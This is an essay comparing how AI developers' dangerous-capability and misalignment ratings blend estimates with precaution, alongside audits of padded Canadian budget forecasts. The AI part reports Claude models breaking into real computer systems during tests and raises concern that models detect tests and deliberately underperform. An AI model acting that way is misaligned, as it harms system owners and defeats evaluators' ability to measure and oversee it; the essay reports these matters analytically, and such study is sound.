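A developer's own evaluators may overstate a new model's danger if the company has already built safeguards for an earlier one, since reusing them costs much less than building them did. The evaluators then have little reason to argue that the new model is below the threshold, and may get the blame if they argue this and are wrong.

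Outside evaluators have more freedom to disagree, but many depend on the developer, as METR depended on OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an evaluator may soften a conclusion to keep the relationship. An evaluator who sells to many clients could also have a motive to overstate the danger, because demand for evaluations grows when people think models are dangerous.

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, with access like an employee's, but answers to another organization. Seeing more of the evidence makes it easier for the assessor to give an honest estimate and harder to make excuses for not giving one. Daily contact with the developer's staff could make the assessor more sympathetic to their view, or more alarmed by what the staff know.

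Government institutes most resemble the Italian officials and the intelligence agencies. They lose no sales when a company delays a model, and after a disaster, politicians will ask why nobody warned them. But governments also want successful AI industries, and Tetlock and Mellers point out that a legitimate request for a second look is hard to distinguish from pressure to reach a convenient conclusion.

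A record showing that evaluators privately believed a lower number than the one they published would be direct evidence of padding. None of the accounts of AI evaluation described here includes such a record. Karnofsky gives testimony that a developer's assessments were under pressure to report less danger. Developers could collect better evidence with little effort by having each evaluator write down a private estimate before anyone discusses what the result will trigger.

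## How AI developers' reports of 2025 and 2026 combine estimate and margin

Readers have to infer evaluators' private estimates from the wording of published ratings. If a developer writes that a model is probably below a threshold but that the developer has added safeguards anyway, readers learn both the estimate and the precaution. Readers who are told only that the risk is "low" can't tell how much of that rating reflects the estimate and how much reflects precaution. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published both kinds of rating, sometimes in the same document.

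### Safeguards without proof of danger

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people make biological weapons. The model's *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of test, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, long virology tasks, and attempts to get dangerous DNA past the screening that DNA suppliers use. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out the kind of uplift that its ASL-3 safeguards are meant to guard against, so it released the model with those safeguards.

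OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI decided to "treat" the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of this ability and called its approach precautionary.

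Both companies said they had added caution in their safeguards, but neither said how likely it thought the danger was. Suppose "ruled out" means a probability below 5% and "definitive evidence" means one above 95%. Then "we can't rule it out" fits any probability above 5%, and "we have no definitive evidence" fits any probability below 95%. An evaluator who puts the probability at 10% and one who puts it at 90% could both honestly write either sentence.

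Those two beliefs would imply very different margins. A developer who adds safeguards when it sees a 10% chance that they are needed must think omitting necessary safeguards is at least nine times as bad as adding needless ones, since it will add needless ones nine times for every time they are needed. At 90%, a developer would add them even if it thought both mistakes were equally bad, so the decision might include no margin.

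The two companies also explained their caution differently. Anthropic was applying the rule in its published policy, while OpenAI wrote that it had "chosen" to be precautionary. Outsiders can use a published rule to predict what a developer will do with the next ambiguous model, which is harder when the developer describes its caution as a choice.

A margin in the safeguards also protects people only where the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons hadn't covered those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone who assumed during those eleven months that the filters covered every conversation underestimated the remaining risk. Fixing that mistake means correcting the estimate, however cautious the original decision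 was.

### "Judge", "treat" and "may cross"

In September 2026, Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

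Anthropic wrote in the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that "we judge" the model to have CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed discussion, however, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold, and explained that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having these capabilities. It concluded from its automated tests and other evidence that the new model "may cross" the threshold. People who read only the summary will think Anthropic believes the model is over the threshold, when the detailed discussion describes only a possibility and a decision to be careful.

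In July, Anthropic had written that it would "treat" another model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. If the evidence had become much stronger by September, that could explain the change of verb, but the published results give little sign of this:

- On a virology test with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.59 for Mythos 5, an earlier model. All three were far above the experts' average of 0.221.
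- On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.
- When asked to design DNA that would evade screening, it met all five criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten.
- Biology experts who had tested both models rated its help as equal to or worse than that of Mythos 5.

Even the order of the scores on the image test is unreliable. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, and Anthropic doesn't consider such differences meaningful. Anthropic described the new model's overall gains as modest and gave it the same CB-1 designation as Mythos 5.

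The change from "treat" to "judge" probably comes from how the summary was written. The summary also describes CB-1 as meaningful help with synthesizing a known weapon, which is an easier standard to meet than significant help with making and deploying one that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could be confident that a model meets the easier standard and still be unsure about the harder one, so the change of verb doesn't show that its belief changed.

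Anthropic explained that once it has the safeguards for a threshold in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the precaution can gradually replace the estimate. After several models, it may be unclear whether the company still can't rule out the danger or has become nearly certain of it.

### An estimate with the margin beside it

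Anthropic separated its estimate from its precautionary margin much better at the higher threshold, CB-2. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, described this judgement as somewhat uncertain, and still restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research. Readers can therefore distinguish Anthropic's estimate from the precaution it added.

A reader can also examine the reasons. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Testers found that it accepted bad premises, rarely produced new ideas, and sometimes misrepresented published findings and drew up unrealistic laboratory plans.

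Other evidence suggested that the model was more capable. In a 16-hour exercise, teams of biologists and specialists in AI models designed a defense against an engineered crop disease. The best team without a plant disease specialist outscored one of the teams that had one on every measure, and seven of the nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Someone who gives this exercise more weight could reasonably estimate a higher chance than Anthropic does that the model reaches CB-2, without disputing the extra safeguards.

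The experts generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final model's, so it modestly lowered its confidence. But an error with a known direction also calls for correcting the estimate, in this case by raising the estimate of what the final model can do. The correction is probably small, since Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version.

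Anthropic estimated the model's score on an index of general ability at 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00, but it described its confidence about the CB-2 threshold only in words. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 35% chance that the model is over the threshold.

Readers also cannot assume that Anthropic always treats doubtful results as dangerous. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models. In biology, Anthropic had treated models as over a threshold on inconclusive evidence. The difference may be justified, because a biological weapon could do more damage or because the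 manipulation test is worse, but readers have to guess the reason.

METR's contribution to the same document contains an estimate with no apparent margin. After examining information from Anthropic and running a few tests of its own, METR thought Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It described parts of its reasoning as tentative and said it wasn't checking whether the model complied with any particular threshold. METR therefore had no decision rule to apply and could simply report what it believed.

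### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that its models will do catastrophic harm through misalignment, roughly meaning behavior that a well-informed person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. In August 2026 it raised this rating from "very low" to "low". It later said the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents, although it believed its arguments likely still supported a lower rating.

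Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, objects that Anthropic had relied on its ability to notice misbehavior but found these incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records.

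New uncertainty of this kind can properly raise an expected risk. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic breaks down the risk from each kind of misalignment:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Suppose Anthropic's staff had believed that 10% of the harm would get past their monitoring and security. After the incidents, they still think 10% is the most likely figure, but they see a one-in-five chance that their protections would let 60% through. The expected share is now 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. If nothing else has changed, the expected risk has doubled, and by the equal-cost test this change is a correction.

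Greater uncertainty doesn't always raise the estimate. If the staff had become unsure whether the share was 5% or 15%, and thought each equally likely, the average would still be 10%. But an estimate of 10% can be too high by at most 10 percentage points and too low by as many as 90, so serious new doubts about a small risk will usually raise the estimate.

Greater uncertainty raises the chance of being over a capability threshold when the best estimate is below the threshold, and lowers it when the best estimate is above. In the running example, where the best estimate is 10 points and the threshold is 15, doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of being over the threshold from 16% to 31%. If the best estimate were 20 points, the same doubling would reduce the chance from 84% to 69%.

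The rating alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's expected risk rose. Suppose "very low" means less than 1 in 1,000 and "low" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. One team raises its estimate from 0.8 to 1.6 in 1,000 because of new doubts about its monitoring. Another team keeps its estimate at 0.8 in 1,000 but chooses the higher rating as a precaution. Both teams report "low", though only the first thinks the expected risk has increased.

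Anthropic's wording fits either a precautionary margin or a calibrated estimate. As Mowshowitz presents the argument, Anthropic's claims imply a very low risk, which it raises to low "in an abundance of caution", and that sounds like a precautionary margin. But Anthropic thought only that its arguments "likely" supported the lower rating, and a calibrated estimate has to include the chance that they don't.

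Mowshowitz points out a third possibility. One of the report's eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as from poisoned training data, is low. If the overall rating includes this risk, it can't be below low, with or without added caution. He would choose "low" himself, because he thinks the whole argument is uncertain enough to justify it even if he accepted the individual claims.

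Anthropic had kept the old label, "very low", through some earlier increases in risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 as very low but not fully negligible. In a later assessment, Anthropic called it very low but higher than for previous models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anyone who followed only the labels would have missed these increases and then seen a jump in August, even though Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old label.

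Anthropic reported the change as a rise in uncertainty, but the headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presents it as a rise in risk. That is a natural way to read a higher rating, and it may be correct.

In the same August report, Anthropic expressed its doubts about automated AI research more clearly. It rated the risk as low and stated separately that it was less confident than in previous reports. According to Anthropic's September account, it gave two reasons: its most concrete tests had become too easy for the models, and there were early signs that research might be speeding up.

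Later evidence could help to distinguish a correction from a margin. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe. The missed incident is a reason to trust the original scan less, but the wider search suggests that such incidents are rare. If Anthropic raised its rating because it didn't know how many incidents it had missed, the search should have reduced that uncertainty and lowered the expected risk. The search doesn't weaken the reason for the higher rating if Anthropic raised it because a catastrophe would be much worse than a false alarm.

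For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February report, reviewers also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with that kind of access could ask what probability the staff had in mind before and after the incidents, which would help separate their estimate from any margin. A reviewer with only the report can judge whether the written argument supports the rating but can't recover an unrecorded estimate.

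### From "treating" to "determined"

OpenAI's wording became firmer during 2026. In July, OpenAI was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High, much as it had treated ChatGPT agent a year earlier, and it used the same verb for an updated release in August. In November, it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry and the Critical threshold, one level above High, in cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November determination and reviews the evidence behind it.

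"Determined" suggests that OpenAI believes the models are over these thresholds, whereas "treating" leaves open whether it believes this or is only being careful. The cybersecurity evidence gives "determined" some support, since OpenAI described these models as the most capable it had released for such tasks. The admission is also more credible because it went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

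The evidence explains the verb less well in biology. According to Mowshowitz, scores fell slightly on the tests relevant to High and rose slightly on those relevant to Critical. OpenAI may have gathered enough evidence from the models released since July to become confident, or it may just have changed its style. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but isn't certain. He also worries that they might recognize tests and deliberately underperform, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Evaluators who share that worry should raise their estimate somewhat, but the ratings don't show whether OpenAI did.

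OpenAI determined that Astra reaches High in AI self-improvement and that Sol does not. This difference is weak evidence that the ratings are estimates, because a company that rounded up whenever it was in doubt would more often give related models the same rating.

OpenAI's test conditions can also look more cautious than they are. For the August release, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the models' maximum reasoning effort to get what it called an "upper bound". Maximum effort is the right setting for measuring what a model can do, so using it adds no margin. The scores aren't a true upper bound either, because other people may have better tools. A reader who discounts the scores as an upper bound would therefore be correcting for a margin that OpenAI didn't add.

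### Six ratings compared

None of the statements behind these six ratings includes a probability that the model is over a threshold or will cause a catastrophe. The developer set the margin in every case that has one.

| Rating | Best estimate given | Uncertainty given | Margin stated | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 (May 2025) | No, only that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger | In words | Yes, stronger safeguards | Anthropic, under its published policy |
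| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | No, only that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence | In words | Yes, treated as High | OpenAI, as a stated choice |
| Anthropic's models, misalignment (August 2026) | Arguments likely support "very low" | In words, as having increased | Unclear, because the move to "low" may be partly a correction | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-1 (September 2026) | "May cross" in the discussion, "judge" in the summary | In words | Yes, same treatment as earlier models | Anthropic |
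| Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-2 (September 2026) | Does not cross | In words | Yes, extra safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cybersecurity (November 2026) | Meets Critical | None with the rating | None with the rating | Not applicable |

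## What audits of government budget forecasts found

Finance ministries have made budget forecasts for decades under visibly unequal penalties. A minister who promises a balanced budget and runs a deficit has publicly broken a promise, while one who ends the year with an unexpected surplus can pay off some debt. Each year a ministry predicts its revenue, spending, balance and many smaller items, and auditors later establish the actual figures.

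The danger for government budget forecasters is a deficit, so padding means predicting too little revenue or too much spending. Canada is an unusually good place to look for such padding because its governments treated any deficit as a disgrace from the late 1990s until 2008. Three studies examined how this affected their forecasts.

### Canada's no-deficit rule

In 1994 Canada's finance minister, Paul Martin, promised to meet his deficit-reduction targets "come hell or high water". The government reached a surplus in 1997–98, its first since 1969–70. No government was willing to go back into deficit until the recession that began in late 2008. Joyce (2009), in *Prudent Budgeting and Budgetary Process Effectiveness in Canada's Federal Government*, calls this an unwritten no-deficit rule.

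The rule was hard to keep because the balance is a small difference between two large numbers. Joyce estimated that a 1% error in the revenue forecast, in either direction, would change the balance by about $2 billion (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). The rule also applied to each year separately, so a surplus in one year couldn't make up for a deficit in the next.

Budgets therefore included a declared margin, normally $4 billion for the first year. Of this, $3 billion was a "contingency reserve" and the rest was called "economic prudence". If the reserve wasn't needed, the government used it to pay down debt. The Conservative government that took office in 2006 renamed the reserve "planned debt reduction" and at first kept it at $3 billion. The budget listed these amounts, so readers could add them back to find the forecast.

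But a $4 billion reserve was too small for such a strong promise. Tim O'Neill, a former chief economist of the bank BMO, reviewed the government's forecasts in 2005 and concluded that avoiding a deficit in any single year would take a margin of $7 billion to $9 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that uncertainty about the balance is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $5 billion. A $4 billion reserve then leaves a 21% chance of a deficit each year and only a 9% chance of avoiding one for ten years. An $8 billion reserve reduces the yearly chance of a deficit to about 5% and raises the chance of avoiding one for ten years to 57%. Officials who expected blame for any deficit therefore had a strong reason to find more margin elsewhere.

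### The caution nobody declared

The finance minister had commissioned O'Neill's review after seven surpluses in a row. In a covering letter, which Department of Finance Canada's *Minister of Finance Tables Study on Government’s Economic and Fiscal Forecasting* (2005) reproduces, O'Neill wrote that the commitment never to run a deficit had contributed significantly to the persistent surprises. The next day he gave members of parliament the counts behind this conclusion, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2005). The last column below shows how often a count at least that high would occur if errors were equally likely to go either way each year:

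| Forecast | Years of ten in which it was too cautious | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7 | 17% |
| Debt service costs | 8 | 5% |
| Spending | 9 | 1% |
| Balance | 10 | 0.1% |

O'Neill's revenue count is weak evidence by itself. Joyce studied the budgets from 1997 to 2008 and found a much stronger pattern, with revenue above forecast in all 11 years. He had first removed the effect of new measures announced in each budget, so his count isn't directly comparable with O'Neill's. If errors were equally likely in both directions, 11 out of 11 would happen about once in 2,000 tries. These probabilities assume that each year's error is independent of the others, but a long economic boom could make forecasts too low for years in a row.

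To find where the caution came from, O'Neill looked at the order in which finance officials built the forecast. They averaged several private economic forecasts, then estimated how much revenue such an economy would produce. Joyce quotes O'Neill as finding that the economic forecasts weren't very accurate but didn't persistently err in one direction. If the revenue forecasts did, somebody probably introduced the bias between the two steps. Joyce concludes that officials added hidden caution, which he and O'Neill call "implicit prudence", when they turned the economic forecasts into budget figures.

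Joyce also compared parts of the budget that gave officials different amounts of freedom:

| Part of the budget | How officials arrived at the figure | Joyce's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Their own calculation from private economic forecasts | Too low in all 11 years |
| Debt charges | A forecast of interest rates | Clear pattern of overestimates |
| Major transfers, such as pensions and payments to provinces | Mostly formulas set in law | No systematic bias |
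| Direct program spending | Limits on departments, plus several centrally managed amounts | Too high in all but two years |

The row for transfers is the most informative. Transfers depended on forecasts of the same economy, and officials had the same reason to fear a deficit, but the formulas left them little room to adjust the result. Joyce suggests that officials may also have hesitated to add private margins because so many people from different organizations worked on the major transfers.

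In its 2000 budget, the government came close to admitting that it had built a margin into its forecasts of debt charges when it announced that it would stop adjusting its interest rate forecast upward for prudence. Readers of earlier budgets would have taken the higher rate for what officials expected.

There is less evidence of motive. O'Neill told the committee that he had no direct evidence that the no-deficit rule caused the overcautious forecasts, and that he had inferred it from the pattern of small errors in one direction. His report does contain some testimony about motive. Ellen Russell, an economist at the CCPA, a Canadian research institute, quotes passages from it in which O'Neill describes prudence as a habit that Martin had instilled in the department and one interviewee calls deficits a "cloak of shame".

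O'Neill didn't think officials had behaved badly. He told the committee that someone catching a weekly flight to Guatemala will leave for the airport much earlier than someone catching an hourly flight to Toronto. That is a sensible decision about when to leave, but the finance department did something closer to telling everyone that an hour's drive takes three hours.

It could have declared a larger reserve instead, but Joyce gives several reasons why it didn't. Declaring a larger reserve would have left less money for new programs, which ministers found politically very difficult. Hidden caution also came from many sources, some possibly unknown to the officials who assembled the budget, so they couldn't be sure that declaring a larger reserve would lead anyone to hide less. Joyce thinks it even more likely that the officials were comfortable with the protection they had.

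The extra money appeared gradually during the year, as actual figures replaced forecasts. Surpluses averaged $7 billion a year from 1996 to 2007. Joyce calculates that 47% of the unexpected room in the budget emerged after the last forecast of the year, when it was too late to spend. Under accounting rules, that money went to debt repayment by default. Judy Wasylycia-Leis, an opposition member of the committee, complained to O'Neill that parliament couldn't debate how to use a surplus it learned about only at the end of the year.

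### How much of it was a boom

O'Neill's review drew on a comparison by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who put more weight on luck. Mühleisen, Danninger and colleagues (2005), in *How Do Canadian Budget Forecasts Compare with Those of Other Industrial Countries?*, collected budget forecasts from 11 countries for 1995 to 2003. The table shows the average error for five of them, with a minus sign where the forecast was too low:

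| Country | Economic growth (percentage points) | Revenue (% of actual revenue) | Balance (% of the size of government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −0.48 | −3.8 | −6.5 |
| Switzerland | +0.71 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| United Kingdom | −0.15 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| United States | −0.43 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Germany | +0.96 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

Canada underestimated its budget balance more than any other country in the group, even after Mühleisen and colleagues allowed for the declared reserves. They found that the total error came from many small ones. On average, Canada underestimated every kind of revenue they examined, but the error was not statistically distinguishable from zero for any single tax. An auditor who checked the taxes one at a time might have approved all of them.

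The Canadian economy also did better than almost anyone had expected. When Mühleisen and colleagues accounted for errors in forecasting nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars, the remaining bias in Canada's revenue forecasts was no longer statistically significant. That could mean that the forecasts contained no hidden caution, or that nine years of data were too few to detect it.

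Published averages allow a rough estimate of how much hidden caution Canada's revenue forecasts contained. On average, Canada underestimated nominal GDP by about 2.4% and revenue by 3.8%. Mühleisen and colleagues estimate that each 1% of unexpected nominal GDP raised Canadian revenue about 1.5% above its forecast. Unexpected growth then explains 1.5 × 2.4% = 3.6% of revenue, which leaves only 0.2% for hidden caution. But if revenue grows only in line with GDP, as they say it roughly does in many countries, growth explains 2.4% and leaves 1.4%. By Joyce's rule of thumb, 0.2% of revenue is less than half a billion dollars a year, and 1.4% is nearly $3 billion.

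Nine observations are too few to show whether the higher figure of 1.5 is right. It may be, because some taxes, such as those on profits, can rise faster than the economy in a boom. But it could be too high if officials happened to pad most in the years when growth surprised them most, since the calculation would then count some of the padding as an effect of growth.

Private forecasts offer another comparison, because private forecasters would not have been blamed for a deficit. Mühleisen and colleagues found that, excluding the declared reserves, the government's forecasts of the balance were not significantly less accurate than private ones, which counts against a large hidden margin. In 2005, however, one outside forecaster, Russell, predicted surpluses of $6.8 billion for 2004–05 and $9.5 billion for 2005–06, according to the CCPA, while the government was projecting $3 billion and $4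 billion. The first of those years was the only one in Joyce's study when the balance fell materially short of its target, though he attributes this mainly to accounting adjustments.

Spending forecasts were too high in nine years out of ten, though usually not by much. Unexpected growth is a poor explanation, because O'Neill describes the spending forecasts as largely independent of errors about the economy. O'Neill had to adjust for new measures during the year to find this pattern. It is hard to see in the raw totals because governments spent some of the extra money as it appeared, which pushed actual spending up toward the forecast.

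Mühleisen and colleagues call cautious budgeting a rational response to a rule that makes missing a target much worse than beating it, and they think such caution probably contributed to the forecast errors. Together, the studies make a good case that Canadian officials hid some caution in their forecasts, especially in the figures for debt charges and spending. The studies don't establish how much, even though auditors had verified every outcome.

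### Working back from errors to penalties

Economists study this problem more formally by working out what penalties would explain a forecaster's errors. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann developed a general version of this method in 2005. It applies in reverse the earlier result that a forecaster who faces linear penalties does best to report a particular quantile.

Suppose overestimating revenue costs an official three times as much as underestimating it by the same amount. The official's best forecast is one that they expect to be too low 75% of the time. An economist who sees only the record can therefore count the cautious errors. If a share s of the forecasts erred on the cautious side, the estimated loss ratio is

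s/(1 − s)

Seven cautious errors in ten years give a loss ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and nine in ten give a ratio of 9. Joyce's 11 out of 11 gives no finite estimate, because no ratio is too high to explain a record with no errors in the other direction. It can only be used to set a lower limit. A forecaster with a loss ratio of 3.2 would have about a 5% chance of making 11 cautious errors in a row, so at the usual 95% level the ratio was probably at least 3.2, if the years were independent.

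The loss ratio also depends on how penalties are assumed to grow with the size of the error. If revenue forecasts were too low by $4 billion, $5 billion and $6 billion in three years and too high by $3 billion in a fourth, counting the years in each direction gives a loss ratio of 3. If penalties instead rise with the square of the error, the economist has to compare the total size of the errors in each direction, and the ratio is 15/3 = 5.

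To turn this description of the errors into a test, the economist adds something the forecaster knew at the time, such as whether the economy had just had a good or bad year. With a fixed loss ratio of 3, an official should err on the cautious side about 75% of the time after both. Suppose the record shows 19 cautious errors in the 20 years that followed strong growth, but only 11 in the 20 years that followed a recession. The overall share is still 75%, but a single loss ratio doesn't fit both groups. Either the penalties changed with the economy or the official failed to use available information.

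Elliott and colleagues applied the method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries. They found that allowing for unequal penalties for forecasting too high and too low could significantly change whether the forecasts passed tests of rationality. But those penalties are less obvious than in Canada, because the IMF and the OECD don't face elections over the deficits they forecast.

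American states have also underestimated their revenue. Krol (2013), in *Evaluating state revenue forecasting under a flexible loss function*, notes that earlier researchers often found that revenue forecasts were too low and used available information inefficiently. He reached the same conclusion about California with similar tests, which assume that overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful. That assumption is doubtful for a state budget office, because a shortfall can force cuts halfway through the year. *Consistent underestimation bias, the asymmetrical loss function, and homogeneous sources of bias* (2006) attributes part of the error in state revenue forecasts to overestimates being more harmful than underestimates.

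### A loss ratio for every bias

Almost any steady bias fits some loss ratio, which is a problem for this method. If a budget office's spreadsheet leaves out a small tax and its forecasts are too low in nine years out of ten, the method gives a loss ratio of 9. It would give the same ratio if the forecasts were low because officials feared a deficit, or because officials who faced equal penalties were surprised by a decade of strong growth. The ratio shows how unequal the penalties would have to be to explain the whole bias, but it isn't evidence that they do explain it.

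Checking whether earlier information predicts the errors can reveal some of the other explanations for them. Mühleisen and colleagues found that Canada's revenue errors came in runs, so one year's error helped predict later ones. This could mean that forecasters were slow to recognize the boom. But the data for this test began in 1990, and some growth forecasts from the early 1990s were optimistic. A switch from optimism to caution when Martin made his promise would also produce runs of errors.

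Evidence about the penalties for forecast errors is more convincing, particularly when forecasts change as the penalties do. *Government Forecasts of Budget Balances Under Asymmetric Loss* compares governments with and without fiscal rules, which are formal limits on deficits, debt or spending. It finds that under such a rule, forecasters act as if overpredicting the balance is worse than underpredicting it. The estimated penalties also become more unequal before parliamentary elections and for forecasts further into the future, while the government's ideology makes no difference. A technical error would not explain the change before elections. However, the study infers the penalties from the forecasts, and countries that adopt fiscal rules may differ from others in many ways.

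### Governments that forecast too much money

Government budget forecasts tend to be optimistic rather than padded toward caution. In 2011, the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries and found them too optimistic on average about both growth and budget balances. The bias was larger in booms and in forecasts three years ahead. Lars Jonung and Martin Larch had earlier found significant biases in forecasts by euro-area governments. According to Mühleisen and colleagues, Jonung and Larch called for independent forecasting agencies for that reason.

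Governments also benefit from optimistic forecasts. A government that predicts plenty of revenue can promise tax cuts and new programs without saying how it will pay for them, and the shortfall may not appear until after an election.

Rules against deficits can encourage optimistic forecasts. Frankel found that euro-area governments, whose common rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP, made more optimistic forecasts than other governments. Mühleisen and colleagues also found that countries with fiscal rules tended to overestimate growth, though they compared at most 11 countries. This appears to contradict the Canadian case and the evidence that rules make forecasters cautious.

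The difference may come from what each government is penalized for. Canadian ministers feared an actual deficit, and a cautious forecast made one less likely. A European government also has to show other governments a plan that respects the limit. Suppose its economy is worth 100, it plans to spend 43.3 and it expects revenue of 40. The planned deficit is 3.3% of GDP, over the limit. If the finance ministry raises its growth forecast by one percentage point and expects revenue to rise in proportion, the planned deficit falls to 2.9% without any cuts. This avoids an immediate penalty but makes a later one more likely.

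In Germany, a group of experts that includes people from outside the government estimates tax revenue, but the finance ministry supplies the economic assumptions. According to Mühleisen and colleagues, Germany's government auditor found in 2004 that the tax forecasts had been too optimistic and mostly blamed the ministry's assumptions. Canada divided the work in roughly the opposite way, with outsiders forecasting the economy and the ministry calculating the revenue. In both countries, the suspected bias entered at the step the ministry controlled. Britain has since moved its official forecasts to an independent Office for Budget Responsibility, and Dutch governments have used openly cautious growth forecasts.

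### The dispute over Canada's recent budgets

Canada now runs large deficits, and critics of its recent budgets mostly accuse the government of optimism. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Rosy Forecasts and Weak Fiscal Anchors in This ‘Generational’ Budget* objects that the 2025 budget assumed a much stronger economy than the Bank of Canada did. *Frontier Centre exposes bias in Trudeau budget forecasts*, a press release from the think tank Frontier Centre for Public Policy, calls federal forecasts from 2016 to 2025 consistently biased. It notes that the 2025 budget put that year's deficit at $78.3 billion, about four times the government's 2022 forecast for the same year.

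That comparison shows that the old forecast was wrong but is weak evidence of bias. Government policy and the economy both changed between 2022 and 2025, and a forecaster who assumes current policy will miss any spending that ministers approve later. Auditors have to remove the effects of such decisions before they can judge the forecast, as Joyce and O'Neill tried to do.

Some people think governments still hide caution in their forecasts. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the economist Jim Stanford told members of parliament that he had often seen finance ministers set "deliberately pessimistic" forecasts so that they could beat them. He cited a year in which the federal government had a surplus for 11 months, then returned to deficit because of announcements in the last month.

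Stanford and the Frontier Centre could both be partly right, because a government may be cautious about the coming year and hopeful about later ones. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Review of PBO Economic and Fiscal Projections* (2021) reports a similar pattern in the watchdog's own projections, which tended to underestimate the budget balance in the short term and overestimate it in the long term. A minister's incentives therefore can't be the only possible cause of this pattern.

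In 2026 the two sets of forecasts differed again. CKPGToday reports that the government's spring update showed smaller deficits than the 2025 budget, largely because the economy had done better than expected at the end of 2025, so the supposedly optimistic budget had been too pessimistic on that point. The PBO then projected deficits averaging $4.6 billion a year larger than those in the update, according to insauga's *Budget watchdog forecasts deeper deficits than Ottawa projected in spring update*. The PBO's growth forecast for the year was in line with the private forecasts that the government had used. Most of the gap came from lower income tax revenue and higher program spending, so the PBO and the government again disagreed mainly about how to turn an economic forecast into a budget forecast. Only the final accounts can show which forecast was closer, and one year of accounts won't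 be enough to explain why.

An independent forecaster doesn't necessarily publish a best estimate either. In *Beware the False Comfort in PBO Deficit Projections*, Drummond, Laurin and Robson (2025) warned in October that the PBO's projected deficit of $68.5 billion for that fiscal year was too low because it counted only measures the government had enacted or announced. The budget that followed put the deficit almost $10 billion higher. The PBO had followed its mandate, which is to project what will happen under existing policy, but readers could easily mistake that projection for a prediction of the actual deficit.

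### What carries over to AI evaluation

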